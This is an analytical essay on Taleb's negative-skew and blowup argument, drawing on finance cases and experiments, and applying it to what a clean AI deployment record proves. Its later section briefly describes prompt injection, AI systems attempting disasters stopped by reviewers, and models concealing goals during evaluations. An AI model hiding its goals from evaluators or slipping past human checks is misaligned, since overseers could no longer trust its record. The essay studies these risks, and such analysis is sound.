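# Hidden negative skew and blowup risk: Taleb's idea and its use as an analogy for AI deployment

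## Small steady gains and rare ruinous losses in Taleb's books

Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a Lebanese-born writer and former options trader whose books deal with luck, probability and rare events. Most of them discuss people who earn a little nearly all the time and, once in a long while, lose more than they ever made, as well as people who lose a little nearly all the time and occasionally make a great deal. Taleb thinks onlookers tend to take the steady earners for skilled and the steady losers for fools, and are often wrong about both.

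Some people now reason similarly about artificial intelligence, arguing that each release of a new system seems to go well while the chance or size of a rare disaster may be growing unseen. The terms of the comparison come from options trading, where the idea has a precise meaning and the arithmetic is fairly simple.

### One bet and its reverse

Suppose a monthly bet pays 1 unit of money with probability 99% and loses 150 units with probability 1%. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives an average result of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 150 = −0.51, so someone who kept taking the bet would lose about half a unit a month in the long run.

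The large loss may not happen for a long time. If each month is independent of the others, the chance of getting through *n* months without it is 0.99 to the power *n*.

| Period | Chance of no large loss | Total if no large loss | Average total over all outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 89% | +12 | −6.1 |
| 5 years | 55% | +60 | −30.6 |
| 10 years | 30% | +120 | −61.2 |

Of 1,000 people who take the bet for five years, about 547 will never have a losing month and will finish 60 units ahead. The other 453 will be down about 140 units on average, and together they will lose more than the winners gain in total.

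Statisticians use the term negative skew for this pattern of many small gains and a few very large losses. They measure skew by subtracting the average from each outcome, cubing the differences, averaging the cubes, and dividing by the cube of the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread). Cubing keeps the differences negative for below-average outcomes and gives great weight to extremes. A symmetrical bet has a skew of zero, while this one has a skew of about −9.8.

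Negative skew does not by itself make a bet bad. If the loss were 50 instead of 150, the average would be +0.49 a month, a good bet by ordinary standards. The skewness would still be −9.8, because with only two possible outcomes, skewness depends only on their probabilities. Insurers make money from bets of this kind by collecting premiums from many customers and paying large claims to a few, as long as they charge enough.

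A blowup is a single loss large enough to end the strategy or ruin the person running it. Whether the loss of 150 is a blowup depends on how much the player has. It would barely affect a player with 10,000 units, but it would put a player who began with 100 in debt if it came in the first four years.

With the signs reversed, the player pays 1 unit in 99 months out of 100 and collects 150 in the other. He now gains an average of 0.51 units a month, but has an 89% chance of losing every month for a year and a 55% chance of losing every month for five years. Taleb calls this "bleed", a run of small, bounded losses accepted in return for a rare large gain or for protection. The player can never lose more than 1 unit in a month, but he can run out of money, patience or clients before the gain arrives.

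### Selling options

Options let people trade bets of this kind every day. A put option gives its owner the right to sell a share at a set price on or before a set date. Bloomberg Markets (2008) gave the example of Apple at the end of 2007, when the shares traded at $198 and a buyer could pay 59 cents for the right to sell one at $120. If Apple stayed above $120, the option would expire worthless and the seller would keep the 59 cents. If Apple had fallen to $100, the owner could have bought a share at that price and made the seller buy it for $120. After counting the 59 cents, the seller would have lost $19.41, about 33 times what he had hoped to earn.

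Volatility is how much prices move. Traders describe someone who sells options as short volatility, because the seller earns a steady income while prices move little and loses heavily when they move a lot. The seller can lose money even if the share never reaches the option's set price. When investors become nervous, they bid up the price of options, and a seller who has to get out must buy the option back at the higher price.

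### How often and how much

In the opening chapter of *Fooled by Randomness* (2001), excerpted on the book-recommendation site Shepherd, Taleb uses the term "skewness issue" for the problem that frequent success does not help someone who could not bear the consequences of failing. Chapter 6 is titled "Skewness and Asymmetry" in the 2007 Penguin edition.

In the best-known story in the book, someone at a meeting asked Taleb for his view of the stock market. He said it would probably rise slightly over the following week, and put the chance at "about 70%". A colleague pointed out that he had just boasted of being short a very large quantity of S&P 500 futures, a position that would make money if that index of big American companies fell. Taleb had not changed his mind and felt like selling more, according to the passage as reproduced by Dr Wealth, an investors' blog.

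The arithmetic is the same as in the monthly bet. If a rise would be worth 1% and a fall 10%, the average move is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3%, so it makes sense to bet on a fall even though a rise is more likely. Taleb retold the story almost twenty years later in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), where the trader's boss gets angry on discovering the position. Taleb says the boss confuses the probability of an event with the expected payoff from it. He quotes a saying among traders, "You do not eat forecasts, but P/L" (profit and loss).

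In *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* (2019), Taleb extended the point to criticize researchers who grade forecasters by how often they are right. He argues that such grades track real outcomes only in narrow yes-or-no bets, and mislead most where extreme outcomes dominate. In the monthly bet, for example, a forecaster who predicted a gain every month would be right 99% of the time, but anyone who staked money on the forecasts would lose it.

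*Fooled by Randomness* also describes two traders who lost heavily in the summer of 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt. Carlos bought emerging-market bonds, and bought more whenever they dipped. John bought bonds that yielded 5.5% with money borrowed at 4.5%, and borrowed heavily to magnify the one-point difference. Carlos had made $80 million in earlier years and lost $300 million that summer. John had made $250 million over seven years and lost $600 million in a few days. The figures come from The 7 Circles' *Fooled By Randomness 3*, a chapter-by-chapter summary.

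Philippe Jorion (2001), a specialist in financial risk who reviewed the book for the magazine *Risk*, thought that all the traders who blew up in it had in effect sold options, which brought them a regular income and, once in a long while, "spectacular losses". John and Carlos held bonds, but their payoff had the same shape as a sold put, because a lender to a shaky borrower collects a little extra interest each year and loses most of the loan in a default. Jorion also quotes the book's definition of blowing up, which is losing "more money than one ever expected". This definition emphasizes surprise. The term more usually means taking a loss that puts someone out of business, and John and Carlos blew up in that sense too.

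### "Bleed or Blowup"

Taleb named the contrast in *Bleed or Blowup? Why Do We Prefer Asymmetric Payoffs?*, a 2004 paper in the *Journal of Behavioral Finance* on why people seem drawn to negative skew. He reused the first half of the title for a section in chapter 7 of *The Black Swan* (2007), where he divides people into those exposed to a major blowup without knowing it, like a turkey before the holiday, and those prepared for an event that will surprise others. He writes that in some strategies "you gamble dollars to win a succession of pennies" and seem to be winning all the time, while in others you risk the pennies to win the dollars. His historical example is the summer of 1982, when large American banks lost close to everything they had ever earned.

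Most of the section describes a fictional trader, Nero Tulip, who loses a little money every day but cannot be wiped out by any single event. He made a fortune in the stock market crash of 1987 and had only four good years in nearly two decades of trading. The daily losses wear him down physically, and he copes by refusing to look at any record of his results that covers less than ten years. His clients stay, and pay him, because they regard his trading as insurance.

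Nero thinks bets that often lose a little but occasionally win a lot are worth making if others are suckers for them, meaning that the people on the other side charge too small a premium. In the reversed monthly bet, the player has a 99% chance of losing 1 unit and a 1% chance of gaining 150, so he comes out ahead on average. If the premium rises to 2 units and the possible gain stays the same, he loses an average of 0.48 units a month.

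Taleb believed that the premium was too low. He argued in *Fooled by Randomness* that markets put too low a price on rare events, and that the least likely ones are the most underpriced. Jorion countered that much academic research had found that option prices implied more volatility than markets later showed, even over long periods, which would make buying options "an expensive form of insurance". He added that Warren Buffett, then the richest investor in America, had done well by selling insurance when the price was right. CXO Advisory, an investment research service, notes that *Fooled by Randomness* contains no quantitative evidence that Taleb's strategy earns excess returns.

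Both positions could be true, since options in general could be overpriced while the most remote ones are too cheap. But Taleb's case against selling options blindly is stronger than his case for buying them. The case against selling requires only that a rare large loss can outweigh many small gains, while the case for buying depends on a claim about market prices that he asserts in *Fooled by Randomness* without demonstrating it.

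### Pennies and steamrollers

Traders describe short volatility as picking up pennies in front of a steamroller, or in some versions, nickels in front of a bulldozer. People often associate the saying with Taleb, and it fits his argument, but it does not appear in "Bleed or Blowup", where one might most expect it. The paper refers instead to the exchange of pennies for dollars. In the prologue of *The Black Swan*, "On the Plumage of Birds", Taleb asks why people "see the pennies instead of the dollars".

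*How to Lose Money in Derivatives* (Lleo and Ziemba, 2014) reports a related image from Myron Scholes, a Nobel laureate and a partner in the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management. He described the fund as a giant vacuum cleaner sucking up nickels all over the world, with no mention of a steamroller. The fund lost about 95% of its capital in 1998. The steamroller phrase is probably trading-floor slang with no known author, since the coins and machines vary so much from one version to another, and there is no good reason to credit Taleb with it.

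### Niederhoffer, Empirica and XIV

Victor Niederhoffer was one of the most admired speculators of his day. He averaged 35% a year after fees for fifteen years, and George Soros gave him $100 million to manage. *Blowing Up*, Malcolm Gladwell's (2002) *New Yorker* article on Niederhoffer and Taleb, opens with Taleb's visit to him in 1996.

The collapse came the following year, according to Lleo and Ziemba. Niederhoffer had bet heavily on Thai stocks, which kept falling, and his fund shrank from $120 million to $70 million. He also sold many put options on S&P 500 futures, including some that would pay out if the index fell below 830 by November. These puts had traded at about $4 to $6 in August and September. By October 22 they were down to 60 cents, so anyone who had sold them at the earlier prices had already earned most of the premium.

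Then share prices in Hong Kong tumbled and the fear spread. On Monday, October 27, the S&P futures fell 7%, from 976 to 906, and on Tuesday they touched 876. That was still well above 830, but the puts shot up to around $16. Niederhoffer's broker, Refco, called in his position on Tuesday morning. The fund went from $70 million to minus $20 million. By the end of the week the index was back near 976, and the puts eventually expired worthless, so he would have won the bet if he had been able to hold on.

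Lleo and Ziemba blame the disaster on overbetting and poor diversification, not on option selling alone. They point out that people who had sold similar puts on the stock index itself survived. Those sellers had to deposit much more cash as security, so their positions were small. This matters for Taleb's argument because a bet with negative skew can produce a large loss, but the loss becomes a blowup only if the position is large enough.

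Niederhoffer came back. From February 2002 to April 2006 his new fund, Matador, made money in roughly nine months out of ten and gained 338%, although it lost 30% in one month of 2002. In September 2007 he had to close it after it had fallen by more than 75%, as Felix Salmon, in *The Third Fall of Victor Niederhoffer*, reported from a *New Yorker* profile. (Salmon later conceded that it was really the second fall.)

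Taleb's own fund, Empirica Capital, took the opposite side of such trades, buying options and accepting small, steady losses. Gladwell reported that its traders were mathematically trained and did not believe that markets follow the bell curve. Niederhoffer's fate is good evidence that a seller of options can lose everything after years of success, but it doesn't show that a buyer makes money over the same years, because that depends on what the buyer pays for the options.

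In the 2010s ordinary investors could take Niederhoffer's side of the trade through a brokerage account by buying XIV, a note issued by the bank Credit Suisse. The name is VIX spelled backwards, after the index of expected stock-market volatility. Each day the note returned the opposite of the percentage change in the price of VIX futures. Those futures tend to lose value in calm markets, so the note tended to gain, but if they doubled in one day, it would fall to zero. On February 5, 2018, they came close to doubling, and XIV lost about 96% of its value. An investment that has lost 96% must grow 25-fold to recover. XIV's holders could not wait for a recovery, because Credit Suisse used its right to close the note.

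## Why a good record can hide the loss, and why people accept the bet

In chapter 4 of *The Black Swan*, a farmer feeds a turkey every day for a thousand days. Each meal gives the turkey more reason to think that people wish it well. Shortly before Thanksgiving the butcher arrives, which surprises the turkey but not the butcher. Taleb stresses that the turkey feels safest when its danger is greatest. He adapted the story from Bertrand Russell, who used a chicken.

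The turkey is worse off than someone who takes the monthly bet that pays 1 unit with probability 99% and loses 150 with probability 1%. That player faces the same odds every month, so he learns a little about them from each month without a loss. The turkey's odds change suddenly on a day the farmer chose, and it learns nothing from a thousand quiet days about when that day will come.

### What sixty clean months prove

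Suppose the player does not know the odds and has only a clean record, meaning the large loss has not occurred in that period. If the chance of the loss is *p* each month and the months are independent, the chance of *n* clean months in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set the upper limit for *p* at the value that makes this chance 5%. That value is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

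After 60 months without the loss, its monthly probability could still be as high as 4.9%. The bet breaks even at a probability of 0.66% (1 in 151), and at 4.9% it loses more than 6 units a month on average.

| Clean months | Upper bound on the monthly loss rate | Average monthly result at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22.1% | −32.4 |
| 60 | 4.9% | −6.4 |
| 120 | 2.5% | −2.7 |
| 451 | 0.66% | 0 |

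Ruling out a losing bet at this level of confidence takes about 450 months without a loss, or more than 37 years. This assumes the odds never change. If they worsened in year 30, most of the record would reflect the old odds.

The calculation also assumes that the player knows how large the loss would be. A clean record can show that the loss is rare, but not how large it would be. If the loss were 1,500 units instead of 150, the player would need about 4,500 clean months, or 375 years.

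A clean record is still some evidence that a bet is good. Suppose an investor thinks the monthly chance of loss is equally likely to be 1%, which makes the bet bad, or 0.1%, which makes it good. The bad bet has a 55% chance of going 60 months without a loss, and the good one has a 94% chance. After five clean years, the investor should lower the probability that the bet is bad from 50% to 37%, which is hardly enough to justify risking a fortune on it.

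Taleb goes further in *Meditations on Extremistan*, where he told the podcaster Joseph Walker that a single extreme event can refute a model with thin tails, while a quiet period cannot refute a model with fat tails, in which extreme outcomes are likely or large enough to dominate the average. He concludes that people should assume fat tails unless they know something about the process that rules them out. Biology rules them out for human height, since nobody can grow to 500 kilometres, but prices have no such limit. This is a sensible rule about the burden of proof, but "cannot refute" is a little strong. Quiet periods are evidence against frequent disasters, as the investor's calculation shows, though they are very weak evidence against rare ones.

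### The shadow mean

After 60 months without a loss, the player's observed average is +1 a month, while the true average of the bet is −0.51. Taleb calls the true average the shadow mean. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* he recommends estimating it by fitting a curve to the available data that describes how quickly extreme outcomes become rarer as they get larger, then calculating the average from the whole curve, including the part that nobody has yet observed.

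A typical record of selling volatility is missing the most extreme outcomes, which are all losses, so its average is higher than the shadow mean, the true mean with those extremes included. For deaths in war, the missing extremes are very high death tolls, so the historical average is probably lower than the true one.

The observed average can also be too low. A player who suffers one loss in 60 months averages −1.5, which is below the true average. Over many players the errors cancel out. But the players with clean records are the ones who stay in business and attract new money, so an investor choosing among established funds mostly sees averages that are too high.

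The share of outcomes that look better than the true average depends on the shape of the distribution. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) shows that when losses follow the "eighty-twenty" pattern, in which a fifth of the cases account for four fifths of the total, more than 90% of observations are better than the true average. In the monthly bet, the figure is 99%.

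### Capital Decimation Partners

The tools professional investors use to measure risk may not reveal the danger. The economist Andrew Lo devised a hypothetical hedge fund to show this. In *Risk Management for Hedge Funds*, Lo (2001) argued that traditional measures such as Value-at-Risk fail to capture many of the risks that hedge-fund investors run.

Lo's imaginary fund, Capital Decimation Partners, sold put options on the S&P 500 with strike prices about 7% below the index and no more than three months to expiry. He calculated what the fund would have earned at actual market prices from January 1992 to December 1999. It gained an average of 3.7% a month, against 1.4% for the index, and lost money in only 6 of the 96 months, against 36 for the index. Its Sharpe ratio, which divides the average return above that of a safe investment by the standard deviation of returns, was 1.94, against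 0.98 for the index.

Anyone could have run this strategy without skill or research. The eight years included the turmoil of 1998 but nothing like October 1987, when the index fell by a fifth in a day.

The monthly bet shows why the usual risk measures miss a rare, large loss. Value-at-Risk is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only a small part of the time, say in 5% of months. Because the bet loses in only 1% of months, its Value-at-Risk at that level shows no loss, and would show none even if the possible loss were 150,000 units. The standard deviation also misses the risk until the loss occurs, because identical monthly gains have a standard deviation of zero.

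### Sharing the gains but not the losses

Hedge-fund managers have traditionally charged 2% of their investors' money each year plus 20% of any profits. The economist Paul Krugman, quoted in Calculated Risk's *Hedge Fund Risk and Andy Lo's "Capital Decimation Partners"* (2013), credited Lo with pointing out that a manager paid this way does best by borrowing as much as possible and making risky investments with high returns. The fund will almost certainly go bust eventually, but the manager will be rich by then.

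Taleb and Sandis turned this into a formula. They consider an agent who takes a share of the gains, pays none of the losses, and keeps the job until the first bad period. The agent's expected pay is approximately

share of gains × average gain in a good period × *F*/(1 − *F*),

where *F* is the probability of a good period. The last term is the average number of good periods before the first bad one.

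A manager who takes 20% of the gains from the monthly bet, and is fired after the first loss, can expect 99 good months and 19.8 units in pay. The investors can expect to make 99 units, lose 150, and pay the manager 19.8, which leaves them almost 71 units worse off. If the manager instead chose a bet that gains 1 unit 60% of the time and loses half a unit 40% of the time, the investors would earn 0.4 units a month on average before fees. But the manager could expect only one and a half good months before being fired, and 0.3 units in pay.

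The formula does not include the size of the loss, so the manager's expected pay would stay the same if the loss rose from 150 units to 1,500. An agent paid this way profits from moving risk into the tail, even when this lowers the total return.

Success also tends to attract money. When Taleb and Sandis let the amount at stake grow with each good period, the agent's expected pay rose steeply. With a 90% chance of a good period and a limited number of periods, the multiplier on the agent's pay is about 5.5 if the stakes stay constant and about 446 if they grow at a rate of 0.3 per period. Investors then have the most money at stake when the loss arrives. Taleb and Sandis give the example of IndyMac, an American mortgage lender whose risks kept growing while no losses appeared, until it failed in the subprime crisis.

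The assumption that one bad period ends the job is too strict, since many investors forgive a small loss and some forgive a large one. Niederhoffer was running a new fund less than five years after his collapse in 1997. More patient investors would make the honest bet more attractive to a manager, but few will tolerate years of small, steady losses. Taleb told Walker that people who manage money for institutions need frequent gains, and that this need eventually leads them to sell volatility.

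Taleb and Sandis want people who impose risks on others to share the harm, which they call having skin in the game. They cite Hammurabi's code, under which a builder was put to death if a house he built collapsed and killed its owner. Such a rule discourages people from hiding risk and removes reckless people who believe they are safe. Taleb and Sandis concede that skin in the game may not be enough, since overconfident chief executives sometimes invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. The partners of Long-Term Capital Management had much of their own wealth in the fund when it collapsed, so greed at other people's expense cannot explain what they did.

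### The frequent winner

People may also like steady gains for their own sake, or mistake them for high returns. *Frequent winners explain apparent skewness preferences in experience-based decisions* (Le Mens, Olschewski and Spektor, 2024) reports seven studies on this question. Participants watched the returns of two or more stocks, then chose one. In one version, they saw 30 pairs of dividends and picked the stock they wanted a dividend from.

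Participants tended to choose the stock that had most often paid the most, which the researchers call the frequent-winner effect. This effect usually favours the stock with negative skew, because most of its payments are above its average and only a few are far below. Total return had only a secondary influence, according to the University of Basel's account of the work, *How comparison options affect stock buys* (Lorenz-Meyer, 2024).

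The researchers separated winning often from skewness by changing how the stocks' payments lined up. Two stocks can pay the same amounts in a different order, so that one wins more often. If the first pays 2, 3 and 1 over three days and the second pays 1, 2 and 3, the first pays more on two of the three days. In one study, the two stocks had identical distributions but one won 20 of the 30 comparisons, and participants tended to prefer it. When the researchers arranged for the lottery-like stock to win more often, participants switched to that stock.

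When neither stock won more often, participants leaned towards the lottery-like one, which had rare large gains. Vanunu and Newell (2025), in *The impact of sampling bias on preferences for skewed distributions*, suspected that limited memory explained this. People who watch 30 pairs may remember only those with the biggest differences. In their simulation, the lottery-like stock came out ahead if fewer than ten such pairs counted, and the steady stock did if more than ten counted. Olschewski, Spektor and Le Mens (2025), in *Reply to Vanunu and Newell*, answered that this mechanism would make people choose the lottery-like stock even when the steady one won more often, and they had observed the opposite. Both sides accept that frequent winning matters, but they disagree about what people prefer when both stocks win equally often.

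The effect influences the choice between a fund that sells options and one that buys them. In the monthly bet, the seller beats the buyer in 99 months out of 100. An investor who compares the two month by month will therefore pick the seller nearly every time, even when no fee structure biases the judgment.

Such investors have simply misread the record, so better information should help them. *Craving money* (Payzan-LeNestour and Doran, 2024) tested whether it would. Students bet on whether a cartoon archer would land a shot within four metres of a target, winning $2 if he did and losing $40 if he did not. An "apprentice" archer succeeded about 80% of the time, so betting on one lost $6.40 on average. In one experiment, the researchers told the students beforehand which archers were apprentices.

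Payzan-LeNestour and Doran think that a run of wins creates a craving that can override a person's calculation of the odds. Their model predicts that someone who knows the odds will refuse the bet at first but start taking it after several wins. With parameters fitted to the participants, the chance of taking the bad bet levels off at around 25% from the sixth round of an unbroken winning run. They report that participants behaved as the model predicts. This suggests that disclosing the odds may not be enough to stop people from taking such bets.

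Suffering the loss doesn't always make people more cautious. In *Tail events, emotions and risk taking* (Corgnet, Cornand and Hanaki, 2020), people bid 300 times for an asset that usually paid between 10 and 50 cents but had a 0.66% chance of losing €10. They played with €12 they had earned on an earlier day, so that the loss would hurt. People who saw the loss happen while they did not own the asset tended to lower their bids afterwards. Loss-averse people who suffered it tended to bid more, especially if they had reacted strongly. The asset was worth about 23 cents a round on average, so buying it was reasonable at a low enough price, but the loss had not changed the odds and was no reason to bid more.

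### Lottery tickets

People do not generally like negative skew, since they buy lottery tickets, which lose a little nearly every time and very occasionally pay a fortune. *Skewness Preferences* (2024) also found a strong preference for positive skew in online poker, based on about 4.45 million choices between a safe option and a gamble with known odds.

People accept the bet partly because of how they learn the odds. *Effects of Initial Experiences on Risky Choice* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people gave rare events too much weight when the odds were described to them, and too little when they learned from experience. Lottery buyers see an advertised jackpot, while fund investors see past returns. In *The Experience-Experience Gap* (2025), the usual preference for positive skew reversed when participants learned by making repeated choices. The archery experiments complicate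 this explanation, because some people took a bad bet even though it had been described to them.

In *Separating the Verbalistic from the Mathematical in Risk and Decisions*, Taleb accepts that people overpay for lottery tickets but argues that we can't infer much from this about financial or natural disasters. A lottery has a known maximum prize, whereas a crash or a war has no typical size, so someone can judge its probability fairly well and still be badly wrong about the damage. He cites the bank Morgan Stanley, which predicted the subprime crisis but protected itself only against a small fall, and lost billions when the fall was much deeper.

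He also gives an example in which a fat-tailed quantity has a 2% chance of exceeding some threshold, and fattening the tail raises that chance to 4%. The value of a yes-or-no bet on exceeding the threshold doubles, while the expected value of a payoff that keeps growing with the size of the event rises about 37-fold.

This is a good reason not to apply results from lotteries and poker to market crashes, but it doesn't show that people undervalue crashes. It is doubtful that people generally prefer negative skew, and Taleb's argument against relying on a clean record doesn't depend on such a preference. It is enough that many people judge by frequency when a record is all they have, and that some managers have a financial incentive to let them.

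### Does protection pay?

The economist Eric Falkenstein thinks protection against tail risk is expensive, although it should be cheap if investors neglect that risk. In *Nassim Taleb's Black Swan* (2009), he agrees that selling puts with other people's money can be a racket, but argues that this doesn't make buying them a good investment. The buyer has to pay the dealer's margin and a premium that already allows for disaster.

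Traders express the price of an option as the volatility that would justify it. In May 2006, amid rumours of trouble at General Motors, its shares traded at about $32. One-year options with a set price near that level implied a volatility of 60%, while those with a set price of $15 implied 140%. Buyers were paying a great deal extra for protection against a collapse. Falkenstein cites academic studies in which the most profitable option strategy was selling puts with a set price far below the market price. He says this held even in a study that included the crash of 1987, which Taleb usually argued would have paid for decades of premiums.

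Some of his evidence is weaker. He guesses that Niederhoffer had a better lifetime Sharpe ratio than Taleb's fund Empirica, which gained 60% in 2000, did little afterwards and closed at the end of 2004. But the Sharpe ratio is a poor way to compare sellers of options with buyers, because it makes the sellers look better than they are. Capital Decimation Partners also had an excellent Sharpe ratio.

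The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, who study forecasting, challenged Taleb's side to publish the results of their own tail-protection strategies. Taleb and his coauthors declined in *The Probability Conflation* (2023), replying that such results could not settle a mathematical argument about forecasts, and that trading records are not like soccer scores, "particularly when they can hide tail risks". They are right about the mathematics, but the second point applies much better to sellers of options than to buyers, who know the most they can lose. A buyer's short record may not include a rare large gain, but it shows how much the protection has cost so far.

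The available evidence favors Falkenstein's view of average returns. Taleb could still be right if the largest crash is not yet in the data, though he could make that argument after any number of disappointing decades. A buyer can reasonably want protection without settling this dispute. Homeowners lose money on fire insurance on average, but most sensibly buy it because they could not afford to replace the house.

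## What a record of safe AI deployment can and cannot show

Applied to AI, Taleb's idea becomes an argument with four premises:

1. Deploying AI systems brings frequent, visible gains.
2. A clean record is only weak evidence that no rare disaster is coming.
3. Some of those disasters could be ruinous.
4. The people who decide to deploy would not bear the full loss.

If all four are true, AI companies are in roughly the position of an option seller after five good years. Their results will keep encouraging them to release more systems, whether or not the gains would cover an eventual loss. Releasing AI may still be a good bet, but the results so far are a poor way to judge that.

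The gains are easy to see. *Algorithmic Black Swans* (Noam Kolt, 2023) notes that ChatGPT reached a hundred million users within two months of its release in November 2022. But small losses appeared just as early. Within a week of the release, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow banned answers written with ChatGPT because too many of them were wrong. This complicates the comparison with an option seller, whose good months contain no such losses.

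### Who has argued this way

Taleb uses "black swan" for unexpected events with an extreme impact, and Kolt applied the term to harms such as destabilized political institutions. Kolt expects the risk to grow because more capable systems are not necessarily more trustworthy and people keep using them where more is at stake. In 2024 Joshua Clymer and his co-authors discussed black swans in connection with safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

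A black swan differs from negative skew in that it has to come as a surprise, while someone who takes the monthly bet may know the odds. Kolt's examples of black swans include the COVID-19 pandemic, although he acknowledges in a footnote that Taleb objected to calling it one. People have already described at length many of the AI disasters that worry them, so these would be poor examples of black swans, but they could still be the rare large loss in a bet with negative skew.

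Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, comes closer to the statistical argument. Citing a paper that Taleb co-wrote, he warns that very good average performance can hide rare but severe failures. A 99.9% success rate would be excellent in most AI research, but someone making a safety claim has to account for the other 0.1%. Navaie points to commercial aviation, where designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/*n* rule, a clean record alone would have to cover about three billion flight hours to establish that rate. Regulators therefore also want evidence about specific ways an aircraft could fail.

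Navaie does not propose the same number for AI, which lacks aviation's long record of accidents and well-defined types of failure. He says the mission of safety research is to ensure that catastrophic failures never occur, but concedes that no finite set of tests could establish this for a general-purpose system. The practical question is then how much confidence a given amount of evidence supports.

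Other writers worry that a clean record makes people less careful. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for what happens when an organization relaxes its safety rules, suffers no harm, and comes to treat the lower standard as normal. Some accounts partly blame this for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the term to AI in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison discussed in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Rehberger is especially concerned about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. Companies increasingly let AI systems act on text that could contain such instructions. Usually nothing goes wrong, and the companies drop human checks because "it worked last time".

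In the monthly bet, the odds stay the same however long the player has been winning, but normalization of deviance makes them worse over time. Suppose an AI system attempts something disastrous in 1% of months, and human reviewers stop 95% of the attempts. The monthly chance of a disaster is then 0.05%, and the company has a 97% chance of getting through five years without one. If the company then decides it no longer needs the reviewers and removes them, the monthly chance rises twentyfold, to 1%. The five clean years don't show how large this new risk is, because the reviewers were there the whole time. The mechanism is plausible, but Willison gives no figures for how far companies have relaxed their checks, so the size of its effect is unknown.

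### How much sixty clean months should change a belief

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has argued that successes must count as evidence too. If a disaster would make someone more worried about AI, then months without one should make them less worried. Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, described a popular version of this objection at a panel discussion, saying that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

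How much a safe record should reassure someone depends on the danger he was worried about. Suppose he starts with a 10% belief that a deployment has a 1% monthly chance of disaster and a 90% belief that it has no chance of one. If the danger is real, there is still a 55% chance of 60 months without a disaster. After 60 such months, his belief in the danger should fall to 0.1 × 0.547 / (0.1 × 0.547 + 0.9), or 5.7%.

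| Danger in which he has a 10% belief | Belief after 60 clean months |
|---|---|
| A 10% chance of disaster each month | 0.02% |
| A 1% chance each month | 5.7% |
| A 0.1% chance each month | 9.5% |
| No chance until AI reaches some capability it does not yet have | 10% |

Anyone who expected frequent disasters should admit they were wrong. Someone who feared a 1% monthly risk should be noticeably less worried, though it would take about 239 months without a disaster, nearly twenty years, to lower their belief in that risk to 1%. Someone who thinks the danger begins only with more capable systems has learned nothing from the record so far, because they would have expected it whether or not they were right.

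The same reasoning applies to failed warnings. When people bring up old scares, such as fears about coffee, the blogger Scott Alexander has replied that one mistaken warning can't show that the next will be mistaken. Whether a warning has failed also depends on what exactly was predicted. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI, predicted in 2023 that AI smarter than humans would arrive in 5 to 20 years, so his prediction cannot fail before 2043. Some warnings also prevent the thing they warn about. The year 2000 began without widespread computer failures partly because programmers had spent years fixing the date bug.

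Still, a worry that no evidence of safety could reduce would be suspicious. People who fear future systems should be able to name the capability that would make those systems dangerous, and accept that once AI has it, months without serious incidents are evidence against their view.

### When the next model is different

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relies partly on past experience in its own safety argument. Its *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier models makes it unlikely that the newer ones have severe and pervasive misalignment without anyone knowing. Misalignment here means harmful aims or tendencies that the developers did not intend. The company also cites other evidence, including an assessment of the models themselves, and acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they did, experience with earlier models would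 be about as poor a guide to the newer ones as the turkey's thousand meals were to its future.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess, like Anthropic's, was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but made no redactions.

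How much a safe record shows depends on why the risk was low. If current models have caused no catastrophe because they are not capable of causing one, their record is little help in judging models that are capable of it. Similarly, a child who has never crashed a car because he is too young to drive has not shown that he will drive safely at eighteen.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company's rating for misalignment had risen to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's reading of the company's document. No catastrophe had occurred in between, so a count of catastrophes would have given no reason for the change.

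It may also be hard to tell when models have reached a dangerous capability. Anthropic has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. According to ai.rud.is, models now score too well on Anthropic's best tests of this ability for the tests to measure further progress. Someone who fears only systems above the threshold would then not know which months without an incident to count as evidence of safety.

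Some researchers take good behavior today as reassurance about current models but not about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) is about 90% confident that today's systems do roughly what developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs. If that is true now, he thinks there is about an 80% chance that it will remain true up to early superintelligence. He still thinks misalignment could carry a risk of existential catastrophe above 10%, because of what systems do on the few remaining inputs.

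Owen Cotton-Barratt, who took part in the same discussion, thought most of the risk comes from systems that consistently have large-scale unintended goals, though he was not confident. Consistently bad goals would probably leave more traces in ordinary use than rare ones, unless the system concealed them. Navaie warns that advanced models may conceal such goals during evaluations, so even a passed test could be a sign of deception. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, finds no settled way to measure whether powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and thinks it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even a few months ahead.

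### Frequent, public failures

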